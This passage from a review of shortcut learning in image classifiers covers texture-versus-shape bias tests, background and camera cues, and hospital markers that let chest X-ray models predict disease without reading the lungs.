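
A network that sees only nine-by-nine-pixel patches can reach 70% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn what a whole animal looks like. The same patches are nearly useless on the stylised images, so stylisation removed most of the local cues.

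ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on the stylised pictures. Its design hadn't changed, so the design can't have forced it to rely on texture.

The retrained network was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, though less accurate on blurred images. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets and then briefly on ImageNet alone raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. That version was also better at locating objects in pictures.

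### Where the preference for texture comes from

Repainted photographs are an extreme kind of training data, and people do not learn to see from them. Hermann and colleagues looked for more ordinary causes. They first tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. They trained new networks on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, labeling the pictures by shape for some networks and by texture for others.

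The cleanest comparison of shape and texture learning came from Navon figures, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. Each is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The shape and the texture are both letters from the same alphabet, so neither is harder to name in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training for the large letter than for the small ones. This is good evidence that such networks can learn shape when the labels depend on it. Letters are simple shapes, though, so the result doesn't show that the networks would learn how the parts of a horse fit together.

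One cause of texture bias is the random cropping routinely used in training. Networks usually see random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it, so a crop of a dog may contain only fur. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every image around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the other three networks they tested.

They then added changes that resemble variation in ordinary vision, such as different colours, blur and noise. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

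| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
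| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network classifies images by shape more often than by texture, even though it was not trained on any painted photographs. This preference for shape comes with a 5.5-point drop in ImageNet accuracy. Such a drop is expected if texture helps on ImageNet, since a network that uses texture less would then classify fewer images correctly.

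ImageNet has many breeds of dog with similar outlines, so its labels might teach networks to rely on textures such as fur. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks that don't use the labels, such as predicting how far a picture is rotated. Some of these tasks raised shape bias and others lowered it, but all the networks still followed texture most of the time. The breed labels are therefore not the main cause. Changing the architecture also had small effects, even when the design was meant to imitate the brain's visual system.

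A network's later layers contained more information about shape than the network used in its answers. Hermann and colleagues concluded that people and ImageNet networks may differ mainly because they learn from different data. This conclusion fits the evidence on shape bias well for networks of that period, but whether shape bias is the right thing to measure is a separate question.

### Objections to the conflict pictures

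Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the original experiment.

One objection to the shape and texture test used by Geirhos and colleagues is that its textures contain more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour, so a boat with the "texture" of a chair can contain recognisable parts of a chair. The problem is partly one of definition. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with rows of bottles as a bottle texture, so if a network recognises one small bottle in it, the test counts the answer as texture even though the network used shape.

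They also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object. The elephant skin fills the whole picture, while the shape appears only once. A convolutional network adds up evidence from across the picture, so it may answer "elephant" because there is more evidence for one.

The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. The icons are unlikely to account for most of people's 95.9% score, and they can't have affected the networks. The other two objections are more serious because they could lower every network's score.

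Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet still do well when the texture is gone. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and tested 20 people, who chose from written names instead of icons.

The researchers disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as a paw or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

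| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
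| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The CLIP version of ViT learned from pictures paired with captions.

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed much of the texture, but only 28% after fine shuffling. If it had relied on texture alone, smoothing should have greatly reduced its accuracy and shuffling should have had little effect. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mostly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same architecture kept after fine shuffling, though EfficientNet still kept just 24%.

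The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have reduced performance far more. Shuffling also creates straight seams that were absent from the training images, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artifacts could matter. The squares in the fine grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches that gave one BagNet 86.4% on ImageNet, so they should often contain enough information to identify the object. This suggests that either ResNet-50 was using structure that crossed the cuts, or the seams disrupted its predictions.

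Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did on every alteration, including when the filter smoothed the texture. It was most fragile when local shape was broken up. CLIP came within about three points of people in every column.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images and found that the cues it used varied with the training data. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas.

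### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people could recognise the cues in the conflict pictures. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

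Someone who sees a bear covered in an unrecognisable pattern will answer "bear", which counts as a preference for shape. Part of the 95.9% for people in the original result may therefore reflect only that they couldn't tell what the textures were. People and networks still differ, since the networks got many of the same textures right, but the difference could be in recognising textures as well as in preferring shapes.

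Kim and colleagues' next criticism is about arithmetic. A model that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 8% and 2%:

$$\frac{80}{80+20} = \frac{8}{8+2} = 80\%.$$

The first model is good at using shape and the second can hardly use either cue. Shape bias can also rise because a model has become worse at using texture, without getting better at using shape. Something close to this happened when Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a filter that emphasises edges. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, but answers matching the shape went up by only 1.1 points, while answers matching the texture fell by 9.5. The longer list of changes in their table gives stronger evidence of improved shape use, because answers matching the shape more than tripled.

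Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test allows. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only a few categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a rabbit category may record "cat" and credit the network with recognising a cat. Kim and colleagues found that when all labels counted, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures for the same networks and pictures were 20% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

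As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a dataset with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. It scores the two cues separately, against all the labels. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. This is consistent with the older claim that these networks handle texture better, but the shapes and textures come from different objects, which could account for some of the gap.

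### Tests of the whole object

The shape-bias score does not distinguish between using the shape of a part, such as a paw, and using the shape of the whole dog. A network could ignore texture completely and still classify images by paws, ears and sections of outline, without using how these parts are arranged.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes an early experiment by Baker and colleagues, who started with silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but left much of the local outline intact. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks mostly gave the same labels as before. In another version, they kept the overall shape but altered the fine detail of the outline. People had no trouble recognizing these silhouettes, but the networks failed.

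In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used visual anagrams to change an image's overall shape while keeping every piece the same. A visual anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that show one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. They made the pairs with an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the generator calculates one correction that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that would make the second look more like an elephant, and applies both.

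A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries. Unlike shape bias, this score can't go up just because a model gets worse at texture, since both pictures contain the same squares. A BagNet, which uses only small patches, scored near chance, so it is unlikely that models can identify the objects from the seams between squares.

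Results varied widely across the 86 models. Two vision transformers had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, but one recognised both objects in 23.6% of the pairs and the other in 77.8%. The lower-scoring model was trained on labelled pictures, and the higher-scoring one, SigLIP, on pictures with captions. The best models came close to human performance, and all of them were transformers trained either on captioned pictures or on pictures without any labels.

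Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, one of the good models, which scored 61.1%. When they let each patch use only its near neighbours in the middle layers, the score collapsed. When they blocked the near neighbours but left the distant patches available, the score changed little. So this model seems to recognise the anagrams by combining information from distant parts of the picture.

Training on stylised pictures, which had greatly raised shape bias, hardly improved the anagram score. Neither did two other methods that raise shape bias. Most likely, a network trained on stylised pictures learns to ignore surface texture and rely on local contours, without learning how the parts of an object fit together. Across all the models, shape bias explained about 41% of the variation in anagram scores, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable.

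In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a pattern such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and every network did worse than people on the silhouettes.

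This seems to conflict with the anagram results, where the best models nearly matched people, but an anagram still has inner lines and shading, while a silhouette has only an outer edge and looks unlike almost anything in a collection of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues raised this concern in 2018. Some of the errors suggest that the unfamiliarity of the pictures still matters. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that AI models sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles, which are an ImageNet category. Silhouettes also leave out much of what people mean by shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours and shading convey shape too, especially when an object appears from an unusual angle.

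### What survives, and what might explain it

Networks can learn to use either shape or texture, and ordinary changes in training shift the balance between them. The original pictures also exaggerated the contrast with people, so the claim that networks rely on texture and people on shape is too strong. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that many networks make poor use of an object's overall shape. Tests with rearranged silhouettes, anagrams and plain silhouettes all support this claim without depending on style transfer or the shape-bias ratio. The gap between networks and people varies greatly with the model and the test, and the best models have nearly closed it on anagrams.

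Researchers disagree about the cause of texture bias. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that in purely feed-forward convolutional networks, where information passes through the layers only once, the bias comes from the architecture, so more data or augmentation won't fix it. This is hard to reconcile with the shape-bias score of a ResNet-50, which rose from 22% to 81% when the network was trained on new data. The argument is more plausible as a claim about overall shape, because stylised training barely changed the anagram score and the top models were all transformers.

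But a transformer's architecture isn't enough either, since the ViT trained on labelled pictures recognised both objects in fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Training must account for much of the difference between this ViT and SigLIP, but SigLIP learned from captions and also from far more pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of captions and quantity. Training a convolutional network on SigLIP's data and testing it on the anagrams would test Kayyam's argument more directly.

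## Backgrounds, hospitals and cameras as cues in collected images

Cue-conflict experiments use artificial images, such as cats with elephant skin, so they can't show whether shortcuts matter in pictures that people gathered for ordinary reasons. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts in wildlife photographs, ImageNet and hospital archives. This evidence is more realistic but harder to interpret, because two hospitals or two stretches of desert differ in many ways at once, and it is often unclear which difference a network responded to.

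### Wildlife cameras at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when an animal's heat or movement triggers it. Each location has a background that hardly changes and its own mix of species, so a network could learn to associate a particular bush with bobcats. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

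| Input | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away the background shrank the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. Even cropped pictures from different places differ in lighting, camera angle and type of flash (some cameras used infrared). Some of the mistakes also look like ordinary confusion, such as labelling one bobcat "cat" and another, in an unfamiliar pose, "raccoon". The experiment is good evidence that networks of that period did poorly in new places, but weaker evidence that they used the background as a shortcut.

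Using four times as many pictures from each location raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Adding locations made little difference beyond the second, though Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap. They estimated that a network needs about 10,000 examples of an animal to do as well at a new location as it does with 500 at a familiar one. More data therefore helps, as the data-dependence explanation predicts, but very inefficiently when it all comes from the same few places.

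Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species. Given a whole burst of pictures, the detector scored about 85 out of 100 at familiar locations and 84 at new ones. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using this difference by having a general detector find the animals and training a classifier for the new region on a small set of local pictures labelled by biologists. They attributed the drop in accuracy between regions to unseen species as well as new backgrounds. The 2018 pictures are still used to test the effects of geographical change, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

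### Moving objects onto other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background more cleanly. They took ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The new background came from the same class in one test set, so a dog stayed on a dog's background, and from a random class in another. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background.

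The table compares two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on the nine broad classes and one on all of ImageNet. Guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

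The nine-class network lost 14.3 points when the background no longer matched the object, and the ImageNet network lost 6.0. Both networks scored about 20 points lower on the images with random backgrounds than on the original pictures, but the editing caused much of that drop.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone scored 40% to 50%, so backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class. Some of this information comes from the editing rather than the scenery, because Xiao and colleagues made the background-only pictures by covering a box around the object, and the box shows how big the object was. A network trained only on objects on a black background scored about 23% on these pictures, presumably by using the size of the box.

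For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background. The loss of 14 points on random backgrounds is a better guide to ordinary use. They also concluded that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that a network got right in the original version and wrong after a background swap. But the new background may have misled the network even if it didn't need the old one. A plain background would separate these possibilities better. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, includes such controls, with objects on black, white or random noise.

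Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on datasets of different sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest. With more data, accuracy rose on every test, including the one with random backgrounds, but the gap between matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 percentage points. Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly eliminated the gap. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points, though the network did somewhat worse on the original pictures, where the background would have helped.

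These results best fit the dataset-design explanation, since changing what the pictures contained had an effect that a 16-fold increase in their number did not. They don't explain why the network trained on all of ImageNet had a much smaller gap than the nine-class network. Neither the number of pictures nor the finer classes seemed to account for it, and Xiao and colleagues left the question open. The Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, later made background swaps a routine test for methods of removing shortcuts.

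### A search through ImageNet's thousand classes

A background swap tests a cue that someone already suspects. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for unsuspected cues in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a cue harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the network labels it "hummingbird" when no bird is present, but not if it only makes the network more confident about a visible hummingbird.

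Their method splits a network's score for a class into separate contributions. For an image $x$ and class $k$,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where each $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ measures one way in which the training pictures of that class differ from each other. For hummingbirds, one of these contributions is large when a feeder is present, and a feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures. To see what a contribution responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to make the contribution as large as possible. The result for this one showed a feeder and no bird.

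A researcher then looked at ten such images for each class, along with the training pictures that scored highest, and marked those that showed something other than the object. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained. Graffiti triggered "freight car", eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala", and a jet of water triggered "fireboat", even when it came from a fountain. Photographs of bees on a feeder got the label "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

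Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs of the cue without the object, which avoid the cut edges and strange textures of edited pictures. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and scored networks by AUC, which here is the probability that a random photograph of the object gets a higher score for the class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One vision transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 0.850. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes scored 0.917. The larger collection has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing feeders from hummingbirds and eucalyptus from koalas. Networks that had trained on other large collections, including captioned pictures, did no better.

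Each photograph was included in the test only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it, so the photographs are not a fair sample of bird feeders and graffiti. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often a network would make such mistakes in practice.

Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that the cues come mainly from the training set, because networks with different designs picked up the same ones. This is only partly convincing, because all these networks learned to predict labels from pictures by similar methods, so the correlational account also predicts shared cues.

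### How disease rates turn a hospital into a predictor

In medicine, the people who collect the data may not see the background. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its X-rays were also labeled more generously, as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

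Pooling the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH gives these numbers:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

About 10% of the pooled X-rays show pneumonia. Radiographers often place a small metal marker in the picture to label the left or right side, and the markers look different at different hospitals. If a network recognises a Mount Sinai marker, it can raise its estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 10% to 34% without using the lungs. If it recognises an NIH marker, it can lower the estimate to about 1%. Both changes reduce the network's errors, so training favours a network that uses the marker, even though the marker has nothing to do with the disease.

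The AUC of this rule follows from the table. Suppose we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both at random. The one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai 91.5% of the time, and the one without comes from NIH 79.9% of the time. Both are true in 73.1% of pairs, and the rule then ranks the pair correctly. In another 25.2% of pairs both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule gives a tie, which counts as half. The remaining 1.7% of pairs it gets backwards. So

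$$\text{AUC} = 0.731 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.252 = 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for the same rule on their test images, a score many readers would expect from a decent medical test, even though the rule ignores the lungs.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Covering the markers would not have prevented this. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network also separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without a mistake, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency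 patients.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images and 0.815 in Indiana. It did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it had trained. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. AUC measures how often the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and the pooled test overstated its performance because many of the pairs compared a sick patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from the other, which the network could rank by recognizing the hospital.

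To test the mechanism directly, Zech and colleagues then built five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
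| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did equally well on the pooled images and the Indiana images. As the difference between the rates grew, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is much better evidence than a simple comparison between hospitals, because the researchers changed only the rates. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the balanced network's score there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.645 to 0.819, so the rise in the pooled score is more certain than the fall in the Indiana score.

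### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In Zech's data, knowing the hospital still left considerable doubt about the diagnosis. The problem was worse in many early COVID-19 datasets, where the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this arrangement. They took positive images from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from NIH's collection of 112,120. Networks trained on this data did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

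To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the left–right markers and the brightness of the image borders. The researchers then edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of almost 280, a larger change than any of 1,000 swaps of random patches produced. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the predicted odds.

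They considered other reasons for the drop in Valencia. For instance, images in scientific papers probably show unusually clear cases, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and simpler networks had the same problem.

A test at a new hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. The networks used the patient's position in the picture, which differed between positive and negative images in Valencia just as it did in the training data. DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspect that part of the remaining performance came from shortcuts, and conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for less than half of the original performance. Their suspicion is well supported, but the exact share is a guess because they didn't measure how much the shortcuts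 contributed in Valencia.

Collecting both kinds of image from one region did not fix the problem. Networks trained on the Valencia data, whose positive and negative images came from separate but similar collections, also did well on Valencia images and badly on images from elsewhere. Medical expertise may help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes these two checks can still contain other cues.

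### Diet from knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague trained networks on a medically implausible task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, called the networks surprisingly accurate in its statement *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy as moderate.

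Eating habits vary with age, sex and region, and X-rays can contain traces of all three, so the commentary seems to go too far when it adds that the task should have been impossible for a system with any real understanding. *RoentMod* notes that networks can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. The researchers themselves pointed to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinical site. In either case, a network can predict something from an X-ray even though the two have no medical connection, which is a serious problem for researchers who use networks to discover new signs of disease.

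Hill and colleagues also tried to remove the cues, with little success. When they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before, as the correlational explanation predicts. This explanation suggests that a list of known cues will usually be incomplete, though better data collection could still be a cure.

### Traces of cameras and scanners

Ordinary photographs contain the same kind of hidden signal. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier to identify from these numbers how a picture had been processed. With the best encoders, it picked the correct JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

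Cameras also left traces. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each picture, leaving only the edges, so that the classifier couldn't use the subject of the photograph. It still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on captioned pictures, and over 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. These encoders were the most sensitive overall. The researchers suspect that because training on captions seldom alters the pictures much, the encoders don't learn to ignore such traces.

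Ramos and colleagues found that traces of the camera and image processing can help or hurt recognition, depending on whether pictures of the same thing also share the same processing. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues argue that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with the subject of the picture in the training data. For example, photographers use long lenses for football and different exposure times for birds and kitchens.

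Sina's Chinese-language article *你的相机型号，正在悄悄告诉AI你拍的是什么* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied the share of pictures that followed this rule. The stronger the link between class and compression, the more information about compression the trained network retained. The network also became better at identifying camera brands and apertures, which the experiment had not manipulated. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed when the link was weak but fell clearly when the link was strong.

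The natural association between compression and class in ImageNet was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). It was 0.067 in the larger version with 21,000 classes, and compression interfered more with the predictions of networks trained on that version. Camera traces in ordinary photographs are real but probably have little influence on most answers, though their influence grows where the link is strong.

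In small medical studies, the scanning device can easily be correlated with the patient's health. Photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new method, uses light pulses to make tissue give off sound, which reveals blood vessels. In *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, Yesil (2026) reports on a study of four devices and two groups of patients with narrowed leg arteries. Networks identified the individual device with 100% accuracy, even though some of the devices were the same model. When the researchers let the device correlate with the patient's health, the networks used the device to predict disease. Using two machines of the same model therefore does not prevent the problem if a clinic scans its patients on one and its healthy volunteers on the other.

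*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are also widespread in networks trained without labels, even though there is no answer for a cue to correlate with. It used methods that trace a network's output back to parts of its input. A network trained without labels still has to represent some differences between pictures and discard others, and it may represent the scanner better than the disease. Any diagnostic tool later built on that network also receives the scanner information. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a single pre-trained network can pass the same shortcut to many medical tools in this way.

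### Auditing datasets, and how common shortcuts are

A hospital marker can become a shortcut only if the network can detect it and it predicts the label. Both conditions are properties of the data, so one can check them before training. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on a tool for this, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Its full name refers to the "utility" and "detectability" of attributes, which match the two conditions. In a set of medical images, it rated image height and width and the year of collection as the greatest risks. In a set of health records, the riskiest attribute was the doctor's specialty, which ranked above the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

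A systematic search is clearly useful, since few people would have thought to check image height. But it can only cover attributes that someone has recorded, and nobody had noticed the scanner difference at Mount Sinai. A high rating also shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a particular network uses it. Tests on trained networks have gaps too. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, accuracy alone gave no sign of a shortcut. The study also warns that a map of where a network "looks" can highlight the right region while the network uses the wrong feature in it.

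It is hard to tell from these studies how common shortcuts are, because researchers write about failures, such as a network that predicts beer drinking from knee X-rays, but seldom about networks that still work at a new hospital. Even in Zech's study, two of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals showed no significant drop, although both involved the small Indiana dataset. Neuhaus and colleagues came closest to measuring a rate when they searched every ImageNet class and found harmful cues in 23%. An earlier search with looser criteria had found spurious cues in 36%. Both figures are shares of classes with at least one cue, so they can't be converted into a share of wrong answers.

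### When context is legitimate evidence

People also use context. A dark shape in a distant pasture is probably a cow, and Xiao and colleagues accept that the background may be necessary to recognize a blurred or distorted object. Context becomes a problem when it overrides clear evidence, as it did for the bees on the bird feeder.

Hospitals are a harder case because their disease rates differ, so a network can reasonably give the same shadow different probabilities at two hospitals. Suppose a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four (an invented figure). The probability becomes 68% at Mount Sinai, where the starting rate is 34.2%, and about 5% at NIH, where it is 1.2%. A doctor who knew both hospitals would reason the same way. It is a mistake, however, to apply those starting rates to a third hospital whose markers happen to resemble those of one of the first two. It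 is also a mistake to treat the pooled AUC as a measure of how well the network reads lungs. Supplying the local disease rate openly, where staff can correct it, would be safer than letting a network infer it from a metal marker.

Whether a classifier should use location as a cue also depends on its purpose. A list of the species known at a location helps identify a blurry animal there, but a biologist checking whether a new species has arrived needs a classifier that doesn't depend on the list.

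Some cues predict the label at every hospital but are useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a tube, and since the treatment is standard, the link probably holds nearly everywhere. A network that detects tubes could pass a test at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

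## How people and animals compare

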